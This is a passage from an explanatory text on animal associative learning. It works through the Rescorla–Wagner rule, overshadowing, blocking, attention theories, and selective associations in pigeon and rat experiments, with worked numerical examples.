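- *V* is the associative strength of one feature, and Δ*V* is its change on this trial;
- *α* is the salience of that feature;
- *β* is a rate of learning that depends on the reinforcement;
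- *λ* is the greatest total strength that the reinforcement can support, and is 0 when no reinforcement comes;
- Σ*V* is the sum of the strengths of all the features present.

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what the animal expected. All the features present on a trial share this error. If together they already fully predict the food, the error is zero and no feature's association with food changes.

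Suppose the pigeon from the first section starts out knowing nothing about green or triangles. Let *β* and *λ* both be 1, and let the saliences be 0.4 for green and 0.1 for triangular. Before the first rewarded trial, the error is 1 − 0 = 1. Green gains 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and triangular gains 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The sum is now 0.5, so the error on the next trial is 0.5. Green gains another 0.2 and triangular another 0.05.

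| Rewarded trial | Error before the food | Green afterwards | Triangular afterwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.9375 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The error halves on every trial. After *n* trials, green has a strength of 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and triangular has 0.2(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Trials with the red square change nothing, because red and square start at zero and no food comes, so the error is zero. In a split test, the green square has a total strength of 0.8 and the red triangle has 0.2, so this bird should prefer the green square.

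A triangular shape trained without the green colour would become much stronger. Its strength would be 0.1 after one trial, 0.19 after two and about 0.27 after three, and would keep rising towards 1. In the compound it never gets beyond 0.2 because green uses up most of the error first, an effect called overshadowing.

The food determines only the sum of the two strengths. Each rewarded trial contains both features, so both gain from the same error, and green always gains four times as much as triangular because it is four times as salient. Learning stops when the two strengths add up to 1. That happens at 0.8 and 0.2, but other pairs would also leave no error, such as 0.5 and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, or 1 and 0. Four birds with these four pairs of strengths would respond identically to the green triangle, and under this rule further training with it would not change their strengths.

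What decides the split is salience and the strengths with which the animal begins. If green starts at *G*₀ and triangular at *T*₀, their final strengths are

*G* = *G*₀ + 0.8(1 − *G*₀ − *T*₀)

*T* = *T*₀ + 0.2(1 − *G*₀ − *T*₀),

where 0.8 and 0.2 are the two features' shares of the total salience. Differences in either could have sent Reynolds's two birds to different features during the same training.

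Blocking follows when green starts at 1 and triangular at 0. The error is then zero on every compound trial, so triangular stays at 0. If the earlier training stops when green has reached only 0.6, an error of 0.4 remains, and triangular ends at 0.08. This is a partial block, as in Kamin's rats with four noise trials. If triangular starts at 1, green stays at 0 even though it is four times as salient. A later section describes a similar effect in artificial networks.

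The rule also fits Kamin's result with the stronger shock. That shock can support more strength, so *λ* rises and there is an error again. If *λ* rises to 2 when green is at 1, the strength of triangular again rises towards 0.2.

### Weak noises and strong shocks

Pavlov had reported overshadowing in dogs, but some of his dogs had been through earlier experiments with the stronger stimulus, so the effect might have been blocking. Kamin used new rats, and after eight trials with the light and a faint 50-decibel noise, their ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. The faint noise had almost no effect, although rats could learn about it when it was presented alone. After 16 trials with the light and a louder 80-decibel noise, the ratios were 0.05 and 0.25.

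When Kamin repeated this with a shock of 4 milliamps, the overshadowing vanished. Rats almost completely stopped pressing when they saw the light, and also when they heard the faint noise. He concluded that loudness and brightness do not produce overshadowing directly. On his account, the rat learns about the light quickly and the faint noise slowly, so the light blocks the noise partway through training. With a strong shock, the rat learns about both so fast that neither gets far enough ahead to block the other.

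Kamin's ratios also fit a different explanation, based on the Rescorla–Wagner rule. A larger *λ* raises the final strengths of both features but does not change the ratio between them. If the strong shock supports a total strength of 5, a feature with one fifth of the total salience ends with a strength of 1, which may be enough to stop a rat pressing. Once the rat has stopped, the test cannot show that the light is stronger still.

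Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay (2023) studied the same competition in people, using colours and shapes, in *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*. They asked 120 people who could not read Chinese to predict an outcome from a colour, a Chinese character, or a character shown on a colour. The researchers compared each feature of a compound with a feature of the same kind trained alone. They expected colours to be easier to learn, and varied how long people saw the stimuli because they assumed more time would help with the characters. Overshadowing was mostly the same whether people saw the stimuli for one, three or nine seconds. People learned mainly about the more salient kind of feature only at one second.

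### Learning to ignore what is redundant

Following a suggestion by Dickinson and Mackintosh, Pearce and Hall (1980) divide explanations of such failures to learn into two families. In the first, which includes Kamin's account and the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the outcome stops producing learning because the animal expects it. In the second, the feature loses its effect because the animal stops attending to it.

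Nicholas Mackintosh proposed the best-known theory of the second kind in 1975. In it, salience is not fixed. Attention to a feature rises if that feature predicts the outcome better than the others present, and falls if it does not. Each feature also has an error of its own, so in the symbols used above

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − *V*),

where *V* is the strength of that feature alone and *α* changes with experience. A pigeon that already knows about green finds that triangular predicts food no better than green does. It therefore attends less and less to shape, and learning about shape stops. Overshadowing works in the same way, with the more salient feature drawing attention from the other as training continues.

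The theories make different predictions for the first compound trial. With green at 1 and triangular at 0, triangular gains nothing under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Under Mackintosh's theory, it gains 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, as much as it would without any earlier training, because the pigeon has not yet had a chance to learn that shape is redundant. When researchers later gave animals only one compound trial, they still found blocking, which favours the Rescorla–Wagner rule's shared error.

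Kamin's rats learned something about the light on the first compound trial and nothing measurable afterwards. This would support Mackintosh if they had learned the normal amount on that first trial, but Kamin did not compare them with rats that had one compound trial and no earlier training. The light also weakened their suppression on that trial, which suggests that the shock still surprised them a little.

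An animal that has learned to ignore a light should be slow to learn about it later. Experimenters tested this in rabbits with eyeblink conditioning. They trained the rabbits on a tone, added a light, and confirmed that the tone had blocked learning about the light. When they trained the light by itself, these rabbits learned as fast as rabbits with no earlier training. Kamin's rats also showed no sign of having learned to ignore the light. Rats given seven extra compound trials should have had more practice at ignoring it, yet they later learned about it just as fast as rats that had seen it once. Kamin thought some mechanism might still shut out a redundant light after the first trial. If so, the mechanism must stop as soon as the light appears alone.

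Other results are easier to explain with attention. Alcalá and colleagues describe an experiment in which some pigeons learned to choose between colours and others between lines of different tilt. All of them then had to choose between two new colours, and the birds that had begun with colours learned faster. The Rescorla–Wagner rule with fixed saliences doesn't predict this, because neither group had learned anything about the new colours. Some of the old learning might carry over to a similar colour, but it could as easily favour the wrong one. In their own second experiment, Alcalá and colleagues first gave people problems in which only colour, or only the symbol, was relevant. Features of the relevant kind later suffered less from overshadowing.

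A surprise can also restore learning without making the outcome stronger. Kamin gave some rats a second shock five seconds after the usual one on each compound trial, and they learned about the light. New rats trained with both shocks from the beginning learned no faster than usual, so the second shock did not act like a larger *λ*. It may have made the rats go back over what had just happened or made them more alert on the next trial, but Kamin's experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

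The rule also fails to predict how animals treat different kinds of redundant feature. *The fate of redundant cues* examines experiments by John Pearce and colleagues in which food followed feature A, A with X, and B with Y, but did not follow C with Y. X is a blocked feature, since A is enough to predict the food. Y is also unnecessary, because B and C separate the rewarded trials from the unrewarded ones. According to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, A ends at 1 and X at 0. B and Y must add up to 1 and C and Y to 0, so if all features start at zero with the same salience, Y ends at one third. Animals should therefore respond more to Y than to X, but they did the opposite. An attention theory can explain this if the animals learn to ignore Y, which comes before food only half the time.

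Together, the first-trial and rabbit results favour a shared error as the explanation of blocking itself. But salience also seems to change with experience, at least for whole kinds of feature such as colour, and the rule doesn't include that change.

### Failures to find blocking

Kamin, who had used more than a thousand rats by the time he described this work, called blocking robust and easy to reproduce. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported fifteen failed attempts to reproduce it with well-established procedures. They argued that journals' preference for positive results may have made blocking look more reliable than it is. Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that the failures came from the kinds of stimuli used, and that newer theories of conditioning predict no blocking with such stimuli.

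Soto's reply is plausible because blocking requires the animal to treat the added feature as separate. If its learning is configural, what it knows about the noise applies only partly to the compound, so the outcome can still surprise it. Alcalá and colleagues cite a study in which people showed blocking only after earlier training had encouraged them to treat features separately. But a theory that can explain both blocking and its absence is useful only if it predicts which will happen, and the fifteen failures suggest that it did not do so for many experimenters.

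Some apparent blocking may also arise because groups have had different amounts of noise or shock, which can change how they respond to a light even if they have learned nothing about it. *Target-absent controls in blocking experiments with rats* (Taylor, Joseph and colleagues, 2008) describes three experiments that added groups given the same training without the target feature. If these groups also differ in the test, learning about the target cannot be the reason. Kamin's rats with 24 noise trials were a similar control. Their ratio of 0.44 for an unfamiliar light makes it unlikely that the blocked rats had merely become less fearful in general.

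It is also unclear whether a blocked animal fails to learn about the second feature or learns about it but doesn't respond. Kamin extinguished the rats' fear of the noise after the compound trials, and they still did not fear the light. In 1999 Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller reported that extinguishing the first feature made their animals respond to the blocked one, which would mean the animals had already learned about it. Holland found no such recovery in a similar experiment the same year.

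None of this changes the arithmetic of the green triangle, where any split between colour and shape that adds up to 1 predicts the food equally well. But it makes predictions about a particular animal less certain. If a pigeon has already learned to peck at green things, there is some reason to expect that it will learn less about triangles. Whether it has learned nothing about them depends on how separately it treats colour and shape and on how complete the earlier training was, so we still have to test it with the red triangle and the green square.

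## Training that breaks the correlation

To teach a pigeon to go by shape, a trainer can add the red triangle and the green square to the training and give food for both triangles but neither square. Half the green objects and half the red ones then bring food. A bird that chooses green objects gets nothing for pecking the green square and misses the food for the red triangle, so it gets less food than a bird that chooses triangles.

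Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, strengths stop changing once the features of each object add up to the right prediction, which is 1 for food and 0 for none. Suppose the bird treats a square merely as something that isn't a triangle, so that squareness has no strength of its own. Let *G*, *R* and *T* be the strengths of green, red and triangular. The four objects then require:

- *G* + *T* = 1 for the green triangle;
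- *R* + *T* = 1 for the red triangle;
- *G* = 0 for the green square;
- *R* = 0 for the red square.

The only solution is 1 for triangular and 0 for each colour. The original training imposed only the first and last of these conditions, so it allowed any values for green and triangular that added up to 1.

The bird in the earlier example ended with strengths of 0.8 for green and 0.2 for triangular. If red and green each have a salience of 0.4, and triangular has a salience of 0.1, one round of the new training changes the bird's strengths as follows.

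| Trial | Food | Error | Green | Red | Triangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | | | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Green square | No | −0.80 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red triangle | Yes | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Green triangle | Yes | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Red square | No | −0.32 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Red gains strength at first because it appears on a rewarded triangle, then loses some when the red square goes unrewarded. After three rounds, triangular has risen to 0.45 and green has fallen to 0.40. With enough further rounds, triangular approaches 1 and both colours approach 0.

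### A light with better and worse partners

In 1968, Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price published the classic experiment on this kind of training. On every trial, their rats saw a light and heard one of two tones. The two main groups differed only in how the tones related to the reward.

| Group | Light with first tone | Light with second tone | Light overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True discrimination | Always rewarded | Never rewarded | Rewarded half the time |
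| Pseudodiscrimination | Rewarded half the time | Rewarded half the time | Rewarded half the time |

The experimenters then presented the light alone. Rats in the pseudodiscrimination group responded to it more than rats in the other group, although the light had been paired with reward equally often in both groups. Psychologists call this effect relative validity, because a feature's control over behaviour depends on how well it predicts reward compared with the features around it. The result contradicts older theories, such as Kenneth Spence's from the 1930s, in which an animal learns about each feature independently of what it knows about the others.

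The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain the effect only with an extra assumption. Let *X* be the strength of the light, and *A* and *B* the strengths of the tones. If all three start at zero with equal saliences, every trial changes the strengths of the light and one tone by the same amount, so *X* always equals *A* + *B*. In the true discrimination, learning stops when *X* + *A* = 1 and *X* + *B* = 0. Adding these gives 2*X* + *A* + *B* = 1. Since *A* + *B* = *X*, 3*X* = 1 and the light ends at one third.

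In the pseudodiscrimination, the total for each pair of stimuli settles around the level where gains on rewarded trials offset losses on unrewarded ones. If both kinds of trial change strengths at the same rate, that level is one half, so the two totals again add up to 1 and the light again ends at about one third. The rule therefore predicts a lasting difference between the groups only if reward changes strengths faster than its absence does. The rule can include such a difference in speed because its learning rate *β* depends on the reinforcement. If reward works twice as fast, each total in the pseudodiscrimination settles around two thirds and the light ends at about four ninths, compared with one third in the true discrimination.

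Mackintosh's theory of attention doesn't depend on different rates. In the true discrimination, the tones predict the outcome better than the light does, so the rats should attend to the light less and less. In the pseudodiscrimination, neither tone predicts the outcome better than the light does.

*Effect of Relative Stimulus Validity* reports the same effect in rats with another measure, how much a signal suppresses their licking. The researchers wanted to know whether the rats fail to learn about the weaker signal or learn about it but don't respond to it, a question that also arises about blocking.

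In the four-object training, each colour has the same role as the light. Green appears with one shape that always brings food and another that never does. A bird should therefore rely on green less than it would if food followed half of all green objects regardless of shape.

### A tone that was always on

Herbert Jenkins and R. H. Harrison showed in 1960 that a feature can accompany every reward and still gain little control over behavior. Their pigeons pecked at a lit key for food while a 1,000-hertz tone sounded. Some birds heard the tone throughout training, while others also had periods without it, when pecking brought no food.

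The experimenters then tested the birds with other tones, from 300 to 3,500 hertz, and gave no food. A graph of pecking rate against tone frequency is called a generalisation gradient. The graph has a peak if the bird pecks fastest at the trained tone and more slowly at frequencies further from it, and is flat if frequency makes no difference to the bird. The steepness of the gradient therefore measures stimulus control by frequency.

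Birds that heard the tone throughout training produced nearly flat gradients, while birds whose training also included unrewarded periods of silence produced a clear peak at 1,000 hertz. Pigeons can evidently hear the differences between these tones, so poor hearing can't explain the flat gradients.

The same algebra applies here. Let *K* be the strength of the lit key and everything else that is always in the chamber, and let *H* be the strength of the tone. When the tone is always on, training with food requires only that *K* + *H* = 1, so *K* can make up most of the total. Unrewarded periods without the tone add the condition that *K* = 0, so *H* must be 1.

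If the lit key normally weakens the tone's control over pecking, the tone should have more control in the dark. Later experimenters trained pigeons to peck with the 1,000-hertz tone always on, some with a lit key and others in total darkness. The birds trained and tested in the dark had steeper gradients. This looks like overshadowing by the lit key, and it means that the tone can gain control without being contrasted with silence.

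In Jenkins and Harrison's training, the birds could tell the rewarded periods from the silent ones by whether there was a sound, so they didn't need to learn its frequency to get food. They still pecked less at tones far from 1,000 hertz. A trainer can make frequency matter by using a second tone as the S−. The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* describes a version of the experiment in which pigeons got food for pecking during a 1,000-hertz tone but not during a 950-hertz one. These birds also produced peaked gradients, unlike birds that had heard only the 1,000-hertz tone.

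Visual features often gain control without any such contrast. The textbook chapter describes an experiment by Hearst and Koresko, who gave pigeons food for pecking at a key with an upright line on it, then tested them with lines at other angles. After two training sessions, the birds pecked about 50 per cent more at the upright line than at a horizontal one, and after fourteen sessions, more than three times as much. This is possibly because a line on a key has a natural contrast, since pecks at the blank wall beside it bring no food. A tone fills the whole chamber, so the bird can't peck anywhere without hearing it.

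Part of a gradient may also come from how a species perceives the world. Riley and Leuin raised several kinds of bird in light of a single wavelength, 589 nanometres, and trained them to peck at a disc of that wavelength. The birds then pecked more at a disc of 569 nanometres than at one of 550, although they had never been able to compare colours. But ducklings that Peterson raised in the same way had much flatter gradients than ducklings raised normally.

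### When a useful feature stops varying

A stimulus that already controls a bird's pecking can lose some of that control when the training changes. In *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination* (1969), pigeons received lights of various wavelengths paired with sounds of various frequencies. Pecking brought food only at one combination, so the birds needed both the light and the sound. The experimenter then kept one of them fixed at its rewarded value while the other continued to vary. In later tests, the fixed stimulus had lost much of its control over pecking, even though it had been present every time the birds got food.

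The Rescorla–Wagner rule with fixed saliences has difficulty explaining this. Suppose that the rewarded light stays on while the sound varies, that all combinations appear equally often, and that the first stage lasted until each stimulus's gains and losses in strength balanced. The second stage only repeats the kinds of trial with that light that the bird has already had, so the light's gains and losses should still balance and its strength should stay the same. Mackintosh's theory explains the result more simply. A light that never changes no longer helps the bird to tell when pecking will be rewarded, so the bird stops attending to it.

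Mackintosh's theory also implies that training with all four combinations raises attention to the feature that determines the reward. The pigeons that started with colours learned about new colours faster, which supports this. But Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, judge the results of such experiments to be contradictory overall.

### Lighting that decides which feature pays

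A trainer can also make colour matter at some times and shape at others. In *Attention and generalization during a conditional discrimination* (1969), Reynolds and a colleague did this with four pigeons, using the forms and colours from his 1961 experiment but showing each form on each colour. The chamber was either dark or lit by a flashing light, and the lighting signalled whether pecking the displays with triangles or those with red could bring food.

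| Display | Lighting that signals triangles | Lighting that signals red |
|---|---|---|
| White triangle on red | Food | Food |
| White triangle on green | Food | No food |
| White circle on red | No food | Food |
| White circle on green | No food | No food |

A learner that only adds up the strengths of separate features cannot solve this problem, or the one that Born and colleagues set their pigeons. The triangle on green must have a higher total than the circle on red under one lighting and a lower total under the other, but the lighting adds the same strength to both.

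A bird could solve Reynolds's problem by attending to form in one lighting and to colour in the other. It could also learn how to respond to each display as a whole, always pecking at the triangle on red, never pecking at the circle on green, and pecking or not pecking at the other two depending on the lighting.

After the birds had learned the task, the researchers tested them under lighting conditions between and beyond the two used in training. All four birds extended what they had learned to the new conditions, but only two showed a tendency to attend to form or colour according to the lighting. Reynolds concluded that a shift of attention between form and colour could not explain how the lighting controlled the birds' pecking.

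The food in this experiment separated the form rule from the colour rule, because each rule failed in one of the two lightings. But the birds could still meet the requirement in more than one way, and they differed in which way they seemed to use. With only four birds, we can't tell how common each way is.

### Paying more for one feature than another

Reward can also shift control between two features that are both useful. *Relative reinforcer rates determine pigeons’ attention allocation* (Gomes-Ng, Elliffe and Cowie, 2019) describes how Shahan and Podlesnik tested this in 2006. A pigeon saw a vertical or horizontal line on a blue or green background. It was then shown either the two colours or the two lines and had to pick the one it had just seen, so it did best if it had taken in both the colour and the line.

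Shahan and Podlesnik varied how often birds got food for correct choices about colour and about lines. When they gave food more often for correct colour choices, the birds became more accurate about colour and less accurate about the lines. The reverse happened when they gave food more often for correct line choices. Other researchers have found the same pattern with different features, including how long a stimulus lasts.

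This was possible because the experimenters could reward responses to colour and responses to lines on separate trials. Experimenters cannot reward colour and shape separately when they train with only a green triangle and a red square.

Gomes-Ng and her colleagues asked whether reward probability has the same effect when a bird has never seen the two features together. They taught six pigeons to peck a left or right key after seeing red, green, a fast-flashing white light or a slow-flashing one. In one condition, correct choices brought food with a probability of 0.2 after a colour and 0.8 after a flashing light. Other conditions reversed these probabilities or set both to 0.5. In unrewarded tests, the birds saw a colour on one upper key and a flashing light on the other, then chose between two white keys below.

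While the two stimuli were showing, all six birds preferred to peck at the one that had brought more food. Gomes-Ng and colleagues take this as a sign of greater attention to it. But the birds then chose whichever lower key was closer to that stimulus, rather than the one that matched it. The pecks show that the difference in food affected where the birds responded, but they are weaker evidence that it affected what the birds took in, since a bird may simply like to peck at things that have brought it more food.

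Dube and McIlvane ran into a similar problem in 1997 with people who had developmental disabilities. When one stimulus had been rewarded more than another, participants tended to choose it whether or not it was correct. This objection applies less to Shahan and Podlesnik's results, because their birds became more accurate about the more rewarded feature and did not just choose it more often.

Trainers can also reward learners for looking at each stimulus. Some people with intellectual disabilities respond to only a few of the stimuli in front of them, and Dube and colleagues found that this was associated with failing to look at every one. In 2010 they reported an intervention in which participants earned more rewards if they looked at each stimulus for at least half a second. Participants then responded to more of the stimuli, and the intervention worked better than other methods, such as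 prompting.

### What the four objects leave open

The four objects led to a single set of strengths earlier because squareness had no strength of its own. But a pigeon may treat a square as something in its own right. If *S* is the strength of square, the conditions for the two squares become *G* + *S* = 0 and *R* + *S* = 0. Any number *c* then gives an error-free solution:

*G* = *R* = *c*, *T* = 1 − *c*, *S* = −*c*.

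Any three of the four conditions imply the fourth, so the conditions don't fully determine the four unknown strengths, and *c* is free. Whatever the value of *c*, both triangles have a total of 1 and both squares have a total of 0, so the bird pecks at the triangles and leaves the squares alone.

The final strengths depend on the saliences and the starting strengths. If all four strengths start at zero and the saliences are equal, each trial changes one colour and one shape by the same amount. The two colour strengths must then have the same sum as the two shape strengths, so 2*c* = 1 − 2*c* and *c* = 0.25. Triangular ends at 0.75, each colour at 0.25 and square at −0.25, so squareness inhibits pecking. If colour is four times as salient as shape, *c* is 0.4, and triangular ends at 0.6, each colour at 0.4 and square at −0.4.

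Both colours keep some strength, although neither predicts food better than the other. Their strengths are equal, so changing an object from one colour to the other makes no difference to the bird. The colours' strength would matter only for an object that is neither green nor red. If white has no strength, for example, a white triangle would have a total of 0.75 for the first bird and 0.6 for the second. More trials with the four coloured objects would never remove this difference. The trainer could remove it by adding a plain green key and a plain red key, with no food for pecking either. That would force both colours to 0, square to 0 and triangular to 1.

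Every other feature that might have guided the bird must also be separated from shape. Suppose that all the triangles in training were large and all the squares were small. The food would then determine only the combined strength of being triangular and being large, however many colours the trainer used. To separate the two, the training must include a small triangle or a large square. If the triangles are also brighter than the squares, the training also needs a dim triangle or a bright square. A small, dim triangle that brings food would show only that being large and being bright have no combined effect, because one could still encourage pecking while the other discouraged it by the same amount.

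If the bird simply adds up strengths, the trainer can leave out some combinations of features. Four features with two values each make 16 possible objects, but five are enough to fix the totals for all of them. The trainer can start with one object and add one more for each feature, differing from the first only in that feature. With only colour and shape, three objects are enough. If the red square and green square bring no food and the red triangle does, changing red to green adds nothing to the total and changing square to triangle adds 1. The green triangle must then also have a total of 1, even if the bird has never seen it.

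A bird that learns about combinations may not fit this prediction. If it has learned to peck only at red triangles, it will leave the green one alone. If the green triangle is also rewarded in training, the bird may still learn two rewarded combinations instead of one rewarded shape. Testing it with a blue triangle can help to distinguish these possibilities. If the bird readily pecks at the blue triangle but leaves a blue square alone, it has learned something about triangles that extends beyond the two colours used in training.

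## Rats that drank bright, noisy, flavoured water

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a feature has the same salience whatever outcome follows it. So a rat that learns faster about a flavour than about a light when the outcome is illness should also do so when the outcome is a shock. Many psychologists once similarly assumed that features and reinforcements were interchangeable, so that a law of learning found with one set would hold for any other.

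John Garcia came across evidence against this while studying low doses of radiation. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015), the radiation seemed to make rats drink less, but only from a plastic bottle in the radiation chamber. They drank normally from a glass bottle in their home cage. Either the chamber or a slight taste of plastic could have put them off. Garcia and his colleagues suspected the taste, so they flavoured the water in the chamber with saccharin, and the rats then drank far less.

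### Shock, illness and two kinds of feature

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, compared taste with light and sound as features a rat might learn to avoid. Thirsty rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a click. Some of the rats then received an electric shock, while others became ill from X-rays or lithium chloride, a toxic salt.

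After several such trials, the researchers tested the rats with flavoured water without the light and click, and with plain water accompanied by the light and click. A rat that had learned to connect a feature with shock or illness should drink less when that feature was present.

| Outcome in training | Test with flavour alone | Test with light and click alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | Little or no aversion | Strong aversion |
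| Illness | Strong aversion | Little or no aversion |

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If the flavour had simply been more salient, both groups should have avoided it more than the light and click. If illness had been a stronger reinforcer than shock, the ill rats should have shown more aversion in both tests.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule leads to the same conclusion. If two features both start with zero strength, their saliences fix the ratio of their strengths, as with green and triangular earlier. The reinforcement affects learning only through *β* and *λ*, which change both gains by the same factor. Replacing illness with shock can therefore raise or lower both strengths, but it can't change which is larger.

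Domjan points out that this result shows just as much about lights, sounds and shock as it does about taste and illness, since the rats also failed to connect the flavour with shock. People often describe it as showing something special about taste and illness alone.

Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. One reviewer complained that the researchers did not know how X-rays worked as a reinforcement. Garcia's group then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid a particular taste.

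The 2018 review *Classical Conditioning* retells a similar experience of another psychologist, Martin Seligman. He ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce, fell ill that night, and could not stand the sauce afterwards, even though the cause turned out to be flu. He didn't turn against the restaurant or the other guests. But a general tendency to connect taste with illness can't explain why he blamed the sauce rather than the steak, which also had a taste.

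### Whether shock and illness changed what the rats noticed

Garcia and Koelling had no control groups. Every rat was shocked or made ill after drinking, which might have changed how it reacted to the features even if it had learned no connection. In 1976 Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested that shock might make rats more sensitive to lights and sounds in general, and illness more sensitive to tastes.

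Van Miller and Michael Domjan found such effects in 1981. Rats that had just received a shock avoided a new light or noise, but were no warier of a new taste. Rats that had received lithium 35 minutes earlier avoided a new taste, but not a new light or noise. The first effect was gone five minutes after the shock, and the second was gone six hours after the lithium.

To exclude these effects, Miller and Domjan gave rats a single training trial and made sure that each trained rat experienced both shock and illness before the test. The procedure had four steps:

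1. On the first day, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. It then received a shock or an injection of lithium.
2. On the second day, rats that had received the shock got lithium, and rats that had received lithium got the shock.
3. Over the next three days, the rats spent time in the apparatus without either, to remove any fear of the place itself.
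4. On the sixth day, each rat could drink from the spout with its light or flavour, or from one with plain water.

Control rats received harmless saline injections instead. The other rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it, and the flavour if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of connecting the light with illness or the flavour with shock. Each rat was trained with only one of the two features, so overshadowing cannot explain these failures either.

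Another objection is that an animal normally has to drink to get a taste, while a light or sound can reach it whatever it is doing. Garcia and Koelling had dealt with this by making licks produce the light and click. Miller later did the opposite, delivering saccharin through a tube in the rat's mouth and playing a noise, both regardless of what the rat did. Rats trained with shock froze when they heard the noise. Rats trained with illness gaped, wiped their chins and shook their heads when they tasted the saccharin. Neither group reacted this way to the other feature. The result therefore did not depend on measuring how much the rats drank.

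Timing is harder to equate, because illness comes on more slowly than a shock. Rats can learn to avoid a taste even when hours pass before they become ill, but researchers have not found learning over such long delays in other situations. Rats might fail to connect a light with illness only because the illness comes too late, but the delay would not explain why they fail to connect a flavour with a prompt shock.

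### A tone and a red light, for food or against shock

Experiments with pigeons avoided this difference in timing. *Hedonics and the “Selective Associations” Biological Constraint on Learning* (Weiss and Panlilio, 2015) describes one that Foree and LoLordo published in 1973. Hungry pigeons learned to press a foot treadle whenever a 440-hertz tone and a red light came on together for five seconds. For some birds a press brought grain, and for others it prevented an electric shock.

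Foree and LoLordo then presented the tone and the red light separately. The birds that had worked for grain pressed often during the light and seldom during the tone. Those that had worked to avoid shock pressed more during the tone than during the light.

Both groups were trained with the same tone and light, which always came on together, so the difference must lie in how pigeons relate kinds of feature to kinds of outcome. Someone who knew how salient each feature was when the birds worked for food could not have predicted which would control their pressing when they worked to avoid shock.

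Shapiro, Jacobs and LoLordo (1980), in *Stimulus-reinforcer interactions in Pavlovian conditioning of pigeons*, found the same pattern when the birds did not have to do anything. The tone and light ended with either food or shock, so the timing was the same for both outcomes. After training with food, the red light made the birds peck. After training with shock, the tone made them raise their heads and prance. In other birds, which learned about only one feature, only the red light worked as a signal for food and only the tone worked as a signal for shock. Pecking may suit a light better than a tone, but Foree and LoLordo had found the same difference when both groups pressed a treadle.

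In Foree and LoLordo's experiment, a lamp lit the grain when it arrived, so the birds might have connected the red light with food because another light always came with the food. Panlilio and Weiss left out this lamp in 2005. The red light still controlled pressing for food, while the tone controlled pressing to avoid shock.

Rats that press a lever show the same difference, and in 1982 Schindler and Weiss reversed it within individual rats. Rats that first pressed for food during a tone and light relied mainly on the light. When they then had to press to avoid shock, they switched to relying mainly on the tone. Rats given the two tasks in the opposite order switched from the tone to the light.

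### Food against shock, or better against worse

A pigeon that gets food only while a tone and light are on is better off when they are on, while one that risks a shock only while they are on is worse off. Weiss, Panlilio and Schindler (1993), in *Selective associations produced solely with appetitive contingencies*, noticed that earlier experiments had not separated whether the animal was better or worse off from whether it was trained with food or shock. They separated the two by training two groups of rats with food alone.

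One group got food by pressing a lever while the tone and light were on. In the other group, pressing turned the tone and light off after an unpredictable wait, and the rats then got food for not pressing. Both groups therefore pressed at similar rates while the tone and light were on together, but only the first could get food during that time. When the researchers tested the tone and the light separately, the first group made 65 per cent of its presses during the light, compared with about 40 per cent in the second. The ranges of the two groups did not overlap, although there were only ten rats.

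The researchers then ran a similar experiment with shock alone. While the tone and light were on, every rat could postpone the next shock for 25 seconds by pressing the lever. When the tone and light were off, one group got no shocks. The other group got unavoidable shocks at those times, and pressing the lever brought an immediate shock. In testing, the rats that were safe without the tone and light made almost 80 per cent of their presses during the tone. The other group pressed almost entirely during the light.

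These results suggest that rats rely more on the light when the compound signals a change for the better, and more on the tone when it signals a change for the worse. The evidence is less direct for shock than for food. The researchers inferred from other studies that rats would prefer avoidable shocks to unavoidable ones, whereas the rats trained with food showed their preference by working to turn the compound off. In pigeons, making the compound the worse condition in a food task strengthened the tone's control over behaviour, but not beyond the light's.

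This explanation does not extend to Garcia and Koelling's rats, as Weiss and Panlilio accept, because shock and illness are both unpleasant. Rats may therefore have at least two biases, one between tastes and other signals, and another between sounds and lights.

### A salience for each pairing

The simplest way to fit these results into the Rescorla–Wagner rule is to let salience depend on both the feature and the outcome:

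Δ*V* = *α*(*f*, *o*)*β*(*λ* − Σ*V*).

Here *α*(*f*, *o*) is the salience of feature *f* for outcome *o*, and each *V* is how strongly a feature predicts that outcome. The table gives invented saliences for Garcia and Koelling's experiment, with *λ* set to 1 and all strengths starting at zero.

| Outcome | Salience of flavour | Salience of light with click | Final strength of flavour | Final strength of light with click |
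|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shock | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The amended rule fits the double dissociation, but it requires many more measurements. Under the original rule, a researcher could measure the saliences of ten features with one outcome and use them for any other outcome. Under the amended rule, ten features and five outcomes require fifty saliences. The researcher has to find these by experiment, because the rule does not explain why flavour should go with illness or a tone with shock.

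What counts as an outcome is also less clear. In the experiment with shock alone, both groups could postpone shocks in the same way while the tone and light were on, yet they relied on different features. The saliences would also have to depend on what happened when the tone and light were off.

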